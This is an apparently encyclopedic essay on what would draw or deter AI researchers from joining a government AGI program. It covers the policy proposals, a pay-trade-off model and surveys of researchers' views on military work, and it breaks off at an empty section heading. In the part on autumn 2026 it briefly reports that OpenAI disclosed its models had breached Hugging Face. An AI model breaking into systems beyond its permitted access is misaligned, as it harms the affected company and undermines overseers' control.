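# Non-monetary draws and deterrents for AI researchers joining a state AGI program

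## What a state AGI program would be and what joining one would cost

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies aim to build it, and those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. A state AGI program would be a government-directed effort to build AGI. The government might run its own laboratory, pay a contractor to run one, or direct work that stays inside companies. Since 2024, several authors and one official commission have urged or predicted such a program for the United States.

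Few people know how to train frontier models, and most of them work at frontier labs, which pay far more than governments do. Unless a state program took over the labs and kept their salaries, it would have to recruit largely on grounds other than pay. Draws are anything other than pay or equity that makes a researcher more willing to join. They would include a public mission, patriotism, fear of a rival state, concern for safety and access to computing power. Deterrents would include secrecy, bans on publishing, military command, political interference and limits on later careers.

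Several of the deterrents come from classified work, which involves information that a government keeps secret by law because its release could harm national security. Only people with a security clearance, official permission granted after a background investigation, may see this information, and they usually handle it in guarded rooms. In the United States, the strictest kind of room is called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). No full state AGI program has yet tested how AI researchers respond to these conditions, so the evidence on who would join is indirect and mostly American.

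### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the approach of AGI. In its fourth part, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that AI systems much smarter than people (superintelligence) would be decisive in war, so China would make stealing them a top priority, and no startup could keep them secure. He also argued that a chief executive should not command such a weapon, and that only the state could supply both the defences and a chain of command.

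Aschenbrenner thought the government would probably have a relationship with the labs like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he allowed that it might put their researchers on its own payroll. The arrangement could be a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, with the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a SCIF and less freedom to leave. The draws he named were duty, the importance of the work, and the company of the same small circle they already knew in San Francisco. He gave no evidence that researchers would accept these terms. He wrote that most of his friends in San Francisco found it obvious that a project would come once they had considered the idea, but that doesn't show they would work in one.

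An official proposal followed in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as its first recommendation. All twelve members of the Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, voted for the report. Under the recommendation, Congress would fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority mark in defense procurement, which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other business. Neither action deals with recruitment. The Manhattan Project comparison recalls the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, but the recommendation doesn't specify how secret the program would be or who would command it. The emphasis on contracts suggests that most researchers would stay on company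 payrolls. The Commission also set an unusually high bar for AGI, defining it as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year studying the practical side of such a program and interviewed over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they spoke to doubted that the government could run the project day to day, because frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick commitments of talent and money. The Harrises would therefore have the labs build the AI and limit the government to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, of control over the AI itself and of the chain of command. They concluded that if one department had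 to oversee it all, it would probably be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and with guarding nuclear secrets.

Harris and Harris also report a little evidence on what lab staff want. While they were touring a lab for an earlier investigation, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI research, and this researcher was not the only one with that view. This is weak evidence because the investigation drew on whistleblowers and on insiders who already thought their labs' security was poor, and such people are more likely than their colleagues to want the state to step in.

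*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a rival model. Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They accept the case for a huge national effort but would pattern it on the Apollo moon program. Apollo was public and civilian-led, and its technology had both civilian and military uses, whereas the Manhattan Project was classified, military-led and aimed at a single use. Each project took about 0.4 percent of American output a year, which they put at $100 billion today.

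Chessen and Martell's main argument is that secret, military AGI could lose the public's trust, as nuclear power did. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, in part because of its association with the bomb. Secret, military AGI might also provoke a militarized race with China. That race would favor whichever country builds power plants and data centers fastest, and China is very good at both. Since AGI would have uses in almost every field, they expect the winner to be the country that applies it most widely, whoever invents it. Their program would therefore fund education, civilian applications, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect.

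Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can still keep the important knowledge secret. Chessen and Martell think secrecy would probably fail, because the methods behind today's models have spread around the world since 2017. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises answer that without secrecy China gets every American advance without having to develop it. These positions are closer than they look, because a trained model is a file that guards can protect even when the general method is common knowledge, and Chessen and Martell also want to protect the most expensive models from theft. An Apollo-style program would therefore keep some of its work secret too, but a larger share of its staff could presumably publish and talk to friends about their work.

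### Three forms

The choice between Manhattan and Apollo is about secrecy and command, and does not settle who would employ the researchers. Both projects relied heavily on outside organizations. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory for the Army, and companies built most of Apollo's hardware. The employer matters because researchers would face a different mix of draws and deterrents under each arrangement.

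In a government lab, the researchers would become public employees. The appeal to public service is strongest here because no shareholder profits from the work, but most of the deterrents are strongest too. Federal pay rules apply, research managers report directly to political appointees, and federal ethics law restricts what employees may do during and after their service. That law also generally bars employees from official work that affects their own financial interests, so a researcher with shares in a frontier lab would probably have to sell them or obtain a waiver.

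The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories are examples of contractor-run labs. The government owns and funds Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore and sets their missions, while a contractor hires and manages the staff. Harris and Harris mention a variant in which the department would sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centers to oversee the project. A contractor can pay above the civil service scale and gives researchers some insulation from the politicians in office, though how much is uncertain because the government still controls the budget. Secrecy requirements hardly change, because the rules on classified information apply regardless of who employs the researchers.

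Companies working under state orders seem likely to disturb researchers' lives least. Researchers would keep their salaries, shares, colleagues and machines, and the state would add contracts, priority for supplies and security rules. All the proposals for a closed program lean toward this arrangement. Many researchers would be deciding whether to quit rather than whether to join, because their employer would already be part of the program. Their jobs might not remain ordinary company jobs, since Aschenbrenner's version of this arrangement includes vetting, monitoring and a secure site.

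The public mission is less convincing in this form. Harris and Harris suggest letting investors take returns from some of the project's products to keep private money flowing, and a researcher moved by public service may notice that investors benefit too. A merger of the leading labs would matter even more. A researcher who dislikes secrecy can normally move to a competitor, but a merger might leave no comparable one in the country. Some people might then stay in a program they would never have applied to join, and the program could not tell from its headcount how many were there willingly.

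A real program could well mix these arrangements, with an Energy Department office in charge, company researchers doing the technical work and intelligence officers controlling access.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has publicly announced a full program to build AGI. The United States has two initiatives whose names or ambitions might suggest one.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. Through this AI platform, the Energy Department is combining its laboratories' supercomputers and research data with AI models to speed up scientific discovery. Leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing power to it, according to a Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), which urges the president to direct the Mission toward curing cancer. The Mission is not meant to build AGI, but it may matter for a later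 program because it gives the department that the Harrises favoured as overseer some practice in working with frontier labs.

The Super Intelligence Force, created on 4 October 2026, coordinates federal AI policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not function as a research laboratory. Its name follows Trump's attempt to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", as Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton to Lead Federal AI Task* (2026) explains. Clayton, who leads the Force, is a lawyer and former financial regulator who oversees the American intelligence agencies. According to the charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, his vice chairs include the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring rules. The reported charter also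 covers risks to banks, energy, transport and water, and whether labs should have to tell the government about security breaches. The Force must report to the president within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. A related Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, coordinates law enforcement, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* sets out.

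Calls for the state to go further grew louder in the autumn, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership outright, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Alex Karp, who heads the data company Palantir, claimed in September that the labs themselves wanted nationalization as a shelter from lawsuits, though this is a guess at their motives. He was unsure whether the government should do it, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more state involvement without mentioning nationalization. The article also describes how the debate reached Italy,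 where the Five Star Movement, a political party, wants "state-run" AI.

Nationalization alone would not create an AGI program. A government could take over the labs to slow them down, and Ackerman's case rests on who controls the technology, not on winning a race. Some in Congress want the opposite of what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024. Two bills from September 2026 would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Neither has become law. The House bill's definition, given in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, includes AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, so the ban would cover the systems the commission wanted Congress to fund.

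Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models but does not build them. China has state-backed institutes that pursue AGI, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and private companies that build its best-known models.

### The pay gap

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most American federal professionals, stops at $197,200 a year in 2026, and the official rate for a cabinet secretary is $253,100. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. That is more than seven times the General Schedule's ceiling, before salary, and the average covers all staff, so sought-after researchers probably get a good deal more. Meta offered one young researcher a package worth about $250 million over four years, The New York Times reported in the summer of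 2025, but such offers are rare and a poor guide to what a typical researcher would give up. The loss also depends on the form of the program. A civil servant would bear nearly all of it and a contractor's employee somewhat less, while a researcher whose company came under state orders might keep the same salary but still see the shares fall. Karp, in the interview that NDTV reports, expected a lab's value to collapse as soon as it offered the government half the business. Economists have measured how much of such a loss people in other professions will accept for the sake of the work.

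## How researchers trade pay against other things they value

A compensating differential is the extra pay an employer must offer because of a job's bad features, or the amount by which it can lower pay because of the good ones. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who thought that jobs in the same area tend to be about equally attractive once people count everything about them, not only the wage. Sherwin Rosen set out a formal version in *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987).

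Heidi Williams explains in her MIT lecture notes, *Equalizing wage differentials* (2015), that workers in Rosen's model sell their labor and buy the features of the job at the same time. In the simplest case, jobs are either clean or dirty, and each worker has a price for dirt, the extra spending money that would make the dirty job exactly as good as the clean one. A worker takes the dirty job if the wage premium is larger than that price. In a state AGI program, the "dirt" would be everything about the job other than pay. Secrecy would raise most researchers' price. A sense of mission would lower it, and for some people it could fall below zero, meaning they would accept a pay cut to join.

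### The joining condition

Suppose a researcher can either stay at a frontier lab or spend a few years in a state program. Adapting Rosen's model, the researcher joins when

V > u(A + T × L) − u(A + T × G)

- V is how much better the researcher finds the state job than the lab job, leaving out pay, over the whole period of service. Draws raise V and deterrents lower it.
- u converts an amount of money into utility, the economists' term for how well off it makes someone.
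- A is the researcher's savings.
- T is the number of years of service.
- L is yearly pay at the lab.
- G is yearly pay in the state program.

The right-hand side is the utility of the pay a researcher gives up. If the deterrents outweigh the draws, V is negative and nobody joins for lower pay.

Some invented figures show how this works. Let lab pay be $2 million a year and state pay $250,000, and let service last three years. Anyone who joins gives up $5.25 million. Economists often assume that utility is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of someone's money adds the same amount to utility, so a second million matters far more than a twentieth. The condition then becomes

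V > ln((A + T × L) / (A + T × G))

A researcher with $20 million saved would have $26 million after three more years at the lab and $20.75 million after three years in the program. Joining the program means giving up about a fifth of the money he or she would otherwise have, so V needs to be above ln(26/20.75) = 0.23. A researcher with $0.5 million saved would have $6.5 million at the lab or $1.25 million in the program. This researcher gives up about four fifths and needs V above ln(6.5/1.25) = 1.65, about seven times as much.

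Researchers who are already rich may therefore join for less pay. Given the size of the labs' stock awards, savings of several million dollars are probably not rare among people who joined a leading lab early.

The factor of seven depends on some strong assumptions. If an extra dollar were worth the same to rich and poor, the two researchers would need the same V, and if its value fell faster with wealth than the logarithm implies, the difference would be larger than sevenfold. More importantly, the calculation counts savings but ignores expected future earnings. If the researcher with $0.5 million is young and confident of earning another $20 million after leaving the program, the comparison is between $26.5 million and $21.25 million, and the required V drops to 0.22, about the same as for the wealthy colleague. A young researcher's decision may therefore depend less on savings than on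 whether lab salaries will stay high and whether the labs would rehire them.

Someone with $20 million can also retire, start a company or fund their own research, so the program has to be more attractive than the best of these options as well as the lab job. Those who keep working at a lab anyway presumably like something about the work besides the money, which could make them easier or harder to recruit, depending on whether the program offers the same thing.

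### Unvested shares

Labs pay much of their compensation in shares that vest, meaning that they become the employee's property only after a certain period of employment. An employee who leaves early normally loses the rest. If E is the value of those unvested shares, the condition becomes

V > u(A + E + T × L) − u(A + T × G)

A researcher worth $20 million on paper might have $5 million in the bank and $15 million in unvested shares that would all vest within the three years. If the $2 million a year comes on top, the researcher would have $26 million after staying and $5.75 million after leaving, and would join only if V were above 1.51. This person is nearly as hard to recruit as the colleague with $0.5 million saved. Paper wealth is therefore a poor guide to who would come, and a recruiter would do better to ask when a candidate's shares vest. The lab can use the same dates to time a new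 grant shortly before the old one runs out.

Losing unvested equity (E) is mostly not an obstacle when companies work under state orders, because researchers' shares keep vesting. Researchers who move to a government lab lose all of it unless their old employer lets the shares vest while they are on leave, which federal conflict-of-interest rules would probably prevent.

Rosen's model also assumes that workers know exactly what each job is like. This assumption fits a secret program poorly, because a researcher without a clearance cannot see the work before accepting it and has to guess at V. Candidates would have to rely on the program's reputation or on what friends inside were free to tell them.

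### What biologists gave up

Compensating differentials are hard to measure because able people tend to get both better pay and better conditions, so a simple comparison of jobs can make pleasant work seem to pay more (Healthcare Economist, *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?*, 2012). Williams describes a 1977 study in which the economist Robert Lucas matched hourly earnings to official job descriptions. Repetitive jobs paid more, as the theory predicts, but jobs requiring physical strength generally paid less, probably because Lucas could not observe some skill that desk workers had. Following the same people as they change jobs helps but introduces other biases, and Lavetti writes in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023) that estimates have had persistent credibility problems.

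In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), Scott Stern compared the offers that each biologist received at the same time. An able biologist gets higher offers from every employer, so differences among that biologist's own offers should reflect the jobs rather than ability. Between June 1998 and June 1999, he surveyed biologists with PhDs, most of them postdoctoral researchers, who were looking for permanent research posts. He asked about the salary in each offer, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue existing projects. His sample had 66 people with more than one research offer, and 166 offers between them.

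Across the whole sample, salaries hardly varied with permission to publish. Among offers to the same person, though, employers who allowed publishing offered about a quarter less, or roughly $15,000 a year on an average offer of a little over $60,000. Employers who rewarded publishing strongly also offered less. When Stern left out university posts, the discount for permission to publish became smaller and only marginally significant, but the discount for strong rewards remained, at about 20 percent between the bottom and top of his scale. Jobs that let biologists continue their own projects paid less too, although differences between types of employer seem to explain part of this.

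Stern warns that the sample is small. Only 123 offers had usable salary data, and more than 90 percent of offers allowed publishing, so the main estimate probably depends on a dozen or so offers that did not. The estimate also combines two opposing effects. Scientists who like publishing accept lower pay for it, but a firm whose staff publish may learn more from outside science and pass some of the profit on in wages. The taste for publishing could therefore be worth more than the quarter that Stern measured.

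Some evidence suggests that researchers give up less pay than simple comparisons imply. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) finds that the pay gap between universities and industry narrows from 28 to 13 percent after adjusting for personal characteristics and for self-selection, the way a job's features affect who ends up in it. More than half of the gap therefore came from differences between the people in the two sectors rather than from pay that anyone gave up.

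Stern also learned from interviews that biologists saw government labs and medical centers as much like private firms, apart from their formal status. If AI researchers felt the same, state employment in itself would neither attract nor deter them, and the appeal of a job would depend on how the state designed it. This is at best a hint, because none of these biologists was considering a secret weapons-grade project.

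### What PhD candidates said they would want

Stern's method gives an average across a market but shows little about how much individuals differ. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied those differences directly, using data on more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. The candidates chose among hypothetical job offers, according to a Harvard Business Review summary (2015). The median candidate wanted an 18 percent higher salary to accept a job that did not allow publishing, while about 24 percent wanted nothing extra.

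Among the candidates most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would have given up publishing without extra pay, while others would not have given it up for almost any amount. Candidates wanted more pay to give it up if they cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society, and less if they cared about money. Those who rated their own ability highly or came from top institutions also wanted more, but they expected higher pay in any case, so letting them publish did not make them cheaper to hire than their peers.

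In an earlier survey for *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach used a method closer to Rosen's theory. They asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for an industrial research job, once with publishing and once without, keeping the rest of the job the same. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Scientists who valued papers mainly for career reasons wanted less compensation for giving up publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge, presumably because money is a better substitute for a career benefit.

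Sauermann and Roach concluded that a firm can keep results secret cheaply by hiring people who do not care about publishing, but that those people will tend to be less able, so a firm that wants the best scientists will probably have to let them publish. This applies equally to a state that wants to keep its research secret.

Both surveys are weak because respondents had nothing at stake in their answers. A student who says how much pay they would want for a hypothetical job may behave differently with a real offer and a loan to repay. The candidates also rated their own ability, and confident people may ask for more of everything.

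### How well this evidence fits AI researchers

Biologists and PhD candidates resemble AI researchers in some relevant ways. They train for years in fields where people build their reputations by publishing, and the best of them can choose among employers. AI employers have also acted as if publishing mattered to recruits. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that Apple began letting its AI researchers publish that year to attract and keep them. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, said that researchers assume they will publish.

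The people a state program would most want differ from these samples, though, because they have already chosen industry. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag (2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades and found that those who moved to industry published less and patented more. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* similarly reports fewer papers from computer scientists after they moved to top technology firms. A person who has already accepted publishing less at a frontier lab would lose less from a publication ban than Stern's biologists would have. But frontier labs hire very able people, and abler researchers need more extra pay to accept a ban. I would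 guess that the first effect is larger for most lab staff, but no one seems to have measured it.

The amounts of money also differ, since Stern's discount was worth about $15,000 a year. If researchers think in proportions, they might give up a quarter of a $2 million salary, or $500,000, to publish. If they think in dollars, the amount they would give up is trivial beside the pay gap. We can't tell which from these samples, because everyone in them expected an ordinary scientist's salary. The pay cut in the invented example is 87.5 percent, far beyond any trade-off that Stern or Sauermann and Roach measured. They also looked mainly at publishing, whereas a state program would combine several draws and deterrents.

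The closest evidence from AI concerns people who stay in universities. Dinlersoz and Goldschlag found that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. If those academics could have had the industry jobs, some of them are giving up nearly as much as the recruit in the invented example. But firms may be paying for skills that do not show in publication records. Academics also get freedom and openness in return for lower pay, and a closed program would take those away.

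Public and non-profit bodies also hire technical staff for much less than labs pay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives base pay for senior technical roles as $52,000 to $109,000 at the European Union's AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, pays $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles. These bodies find staff, but the paper describes pay as a major barrier to recruitment.

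V also depends on the benefits of the job a researcher leaves. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) finds that AI job advertisements are more likely than others to offer remote work and parental leave, and that the largest companies do not account for this pattern. A program run in secure facilities could match the parental leave but not the remote work.

### The last recruit

To fill its posts, a program has to persuade the marginal recruit, the last person it needs to win over, rather than the average researcher. Williams stresses that the pay difference between two kinds of job reflects only the preferences of people who are close to indifferent between them. Most people who take the job would have accepted less pay.

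Her notes give a formula for the case in which personal prices follow a bell curve:

share who join = Φ((D − M) / S)

If the amounts above lab pay that researchers would want to join the program follow a bell curve, the share who join is Φ((D − M)/S). D is state pay minus lab pay, M is the average of those amounts, S is their standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For example, suppose there are 5,000 qualified researchers, the state pays $1.75 million a year less than the labs, M is $0.5 million a year, and S is $1 million. Then 1.2 percent, or about 61 people, would join.

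Suppose the program improves in a way that lowers everyone's price by $0.5 million. The share who join rises to 4 percent, about 200 people. If the average price instead stays the same but opinions become more divided, so that S is $1.5 million, the share rises to 6.7 percent, about 334 people. The average researcher stays at the lab in all three cases. A feature that a few people love and many dislike, as military work might be, can therefore attract more recruits even while it lowers the average opinion of the program. For the same reason, the posts could still be filled even if most researchers in a survey say they would not join.

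Wealth probably widens the spread in how much pay researchers would need to join. A rich researcher who believes in the mission will give up more money for it than a poorer one, and a rich researcher who hates secrecy will want more money to put up with it.

Higher pay is an expensive remedy. In the original case, the formula implies that a raise of $100,000 a year would bring in about 18 more people, but the 61 who had already agreed would also get it, at a cost of $6.1 million a year.

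These results are sensitive to the shape of the curve's tail, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. The prices that Sauermann and Roach found did not look much like a bell curve, since a cluster of people were at zero and others would refuse almost any price. The marginal recruit also matters less when a program needs particular skills. If only 200 people know how to manage the largest training runs and the program needs 60 of them, it has to recruit almost a third of that group, and enthusiasts from the wider field will not make up for a refusal by most of the 200.

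## What surveys say about AI researchers' willingness to work for the state

The joining condition depends on V, how much better or worse a researcher finds the state job, leaving pay aside. Surveys could help estimate V, but nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about a state AGI program. The closest surveys are about military AI and date from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT and before the labs' present pay. Despite their age, they are still the best evidence on what AI specialists like and dislike about working for the state.

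### Pentagon projects in 2020

The most detailed survey comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in images, and many commentators concluded that the tech industry would not work with the military. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) tested that conclusion in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* They searched LinkedIn for people who listed AI skills and worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them, chosen at random, between March and May 2020.

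Only 160 people answered the survey, a response rate of 4 percent. Some took a short version and others stopped partway, so many of the results are based on answers from fewer than 80 people. Most respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Sixty percent of respondents named engineering as a main activity and 51 percent named applied research; they could name both.

Of the 140 respondents who said how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and under a quarter were negative. Few felt strongly either way. Respondents on the West Coast were no more negative than those on the East Coast, and company size made no significant difference. People who trusted the government, knew more about the Pentagon or had worked on its projects were more positive. According to CSET, Aiken cautioned that the survey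 did not show that knowing more about the Pentagon caused people to feel more positive. People who already like the military may be more likely to take such work and learn about it.

Aiken and colleagues first asked respondents to give, in their own words, the best reason to do Pentagon AI work. About 65 percent mentioned doing good, most often for the country, and 40 percent mentioned research opportunities or funding. When respondents chose from a list instead, interesting problems came first and access to unique resources second, each chosen by a majority. Civic duty and the chance to influence the Pentagon each got just under half. Perhaps people think of doing good first but find interesting work more compelling once reminded of it. The list may also have included too few ways of doing good, since it left out advancing science. In Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense*,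 Aiken said the biggest draw was cutting-edge research on complex problems.

The main downside was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work. A majority of those who chose and ranked it put it first. In open-ended answers, 59 percent of respondents mentioned causing harm. Paperwork, security clearances, under-resourced projects and publishing restrictions were also common choices, while fewer people chose disagreement with the Pentagon's mission, bad reactions from peers or low prestige. Pay was apparently not a listed option, since one respondent wrote "pays less" under "other".

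Respondents who were negative about Pentagon work overwhelmingly chose discomfort with how the work would be used as a reason, and only 6 percent of them (one of 17) chose clearances. Positive respondents chose clearances and poor resources significantly more often. A state AGI program's likeliest recruits are probably people who already accept its purpose, and they may care most about working conditions that the program can partly control. Better secure facilities would do little to attract people who object to the work itself.

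Aiken and colleagues also asked 133 people what would make them more willing. The most common answer, among positive and negative respondents alike, was providing a global benefit such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40 percent chose defensive applications or stronger commitments on safety or privacy. Fewer chose looser publication rules. This is a little surprising, given that biologists accepted lower pay in order to publish, but these respondents all worked in industry, where many had presumably already accepted some secrecy.

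A greater threat to the United States from foreign adversaries would increase willingness for 40 percent of the positive respondents (roughly 21 of 53) but only 9 percent of the negative ones (roughly 3 of 33). Appeals to rivalry with China would therefore work mostly on people who were already fairly easy to recruit. Administrative or other non-combat work would increase willingness for 45 percent of the negative respondents and 25 percent of the positive ones.

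### The experiment

Aiken and colleagues included an experiment in the survey to test how much a project's purpose matters. Each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their company was considering bidding on, then said how willing they would be to work on it.

| Contract | People who read it | Share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | 21 | 86% |
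| The same, with US allies, for global disaster relief | 26 | 81% |
| Augmented reality headsets for US soldiers in battle | 19 | 42% |
| The same, with US allies, for global security | 27 | not stated in the text |
| The Pentagon's own back-office work | 25 | not stated in the text |

The highest and lowest figures, 86 and 42 percent, represent 18 of 21 people and 8 of 19. With groups this small, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 17 to 70 percentage points. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. When Aiken and colleagues combined the American and global versions, average willingness was still significantly higher for humanitarian contracts than for battlefield ones. Working with allies rather than for the United States alone made no significant difference.

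The Pentagon was the customer in every version, so the gap must come mainly from the project's purpose. Many respondents, then, accepted military funding if the work was benign. But those who viewed Pentagon work negatively rated the source of a project's funding as more important than those who viewed it positively did.

Across all five contracts, 64 percent were willing, compared with the 38 percent who had felt positive about Pentagon AI work in general. The gap is partly because two of the contracts were humanitarian, but people who are neutral about an institution may also agree to a specific, harmless-sounding task. The general question is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a real offer.

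The result gives some support to Chessen and Martell's preference for a civilian program modeled on Apollo, though AGI doesn't fit either description well. The same system could forecast storms and plan attacks, and a candidate without a clearance might be unable to tell which use came first. Willingness would then depend on what candidates assumed, and the Pentagon's involvement might lead many to assume battlefield use.

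### Researchers who publish

CSET's respondents were a broad group of people with AI skills. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people closer to the research frontier who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 of these researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey. About four fifths worked in academia, and only a little over half worked in North America.

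Each respondent rated their support for other researchers in their country doing two of three kinds of work for its military or intelligence agencies. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and fire at targets on their own once a person has switched them on, 58 percent were strongly opposed. The figure was 20 percent for surveillance tools and 6 percent for logistics software. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), average support was −1.3 for the weapons, −0.3 for surveillance tools and 0.5 for logistics software.

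As in CSET's experiment, opposition grew as the work came closer to killing. But Zhang and colleagues asked what other people should be free to work on. This is a stricter test of opposition than asking about respondents' own preferences, because someone who would never work on surveillance might still not object to a colleague doing so.

Respondents also rated how much they trusted various institutions to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The table compares their average ratings with those from a 2018 survey of the American public, which used similar but not identical questions.

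| Institution | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research organization like CERN, the European physics laboratory | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 | not asked |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | not comparable |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
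| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | not asked |

The American military was among the institutions that the public trusted most and researchers trusted least. On average, researchers trusted the American government less than OpenAI, and the military less still. The institutions they trusted most look nothing like a secret national project. An open, international program might therefore have started with more goodwill, though researchers do not necessarily want to work for the institutions they trust.

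These ratings have probably changed, because OpenAI in 2019 was a small organization that had just added a for-profit arm. CSET's respondents in 2020 gave a similar ranking, with more than three quarters trusting their own employer and academia, and only minorities trusting American tech companies in general, the government or the military. If lab staff still trust their own lab more than the state, a program would have to overcome that as well as the pay gap.

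CSET's respondents viewed some agencies more favorably than others, however. Most had a favorable view of the National Science Foundation, the standards institute NIST, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Respondents were less favorable toward the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and least favorable toward the Department of Homeland Security. DARPA's rating suggests that a Pentagon connection does not in itself put researchers off. Aiken and colleagues did not ask about the Energy Department, which the Harrises thought the most likely to oversee a state AGI program.

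Answers to Zhang and colleagues' questions about openness suggest that researchers might accept some kinds of secrecy but not others. About 84 percent of respondents thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent thought that they must always share the trained model. A program that published its general methods and kept its models secret would therefore have met most respondents' standards, but one that hid both would not. Also, 59 percent agreed that institutions should discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work before it is published. This is not support for government censorship, because authors would take part in those discussions.

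Respondents rated competition between the United States and China the least important of 13 problems, at 1.77 out of 3, compared with 2.52 among the American public.

### A second survey of tech workers

The RAND Corporation surveyed software engineers and other technical staff between December 2020 and April 2021 and published the results in 2022 as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. It sampled people at large Silicon Valley companies, people at defense contractors and graduates of top computer science departments. CSET compared this survey with its own and reports that RAND had 1,178 responses to CSET's 160, but a response rate of only 1.1 percent.

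Most respondents to RAND's survey were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, overwhelmingly so for uses that were protective or away from the battlefield. They were less comfortable with uses that were more destructive or involved less human oversight, and 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised.

In each of RAND's three groups, more than 75 percent saw China and Russia as serious threats, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting. Few of CSET's negative respondents said that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do Pentagon work, so people may well believe in the threat but not want to help the military counter it. Almost 20 percent of the engineers at defense contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley respondents. These engineers had partly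 selected themselves for military work, so their views are a poor guide to those of lab researchers.

CSET points out that RAND asked how comfortable people were with a use of AI, while its own survey asked whether they would work on a project. CSET treats its question as a measure of behavior, and it is closer to behavior, but it still measures only what people say they would do. The data plan for RAND's survey project, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, names the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and Office of Net Assessment as the project's funders. If the invitation disclosed this, people hostile to the military may have been more likely to ignore it, and those who answered may have softened their criticism.

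### Surveys since 2025

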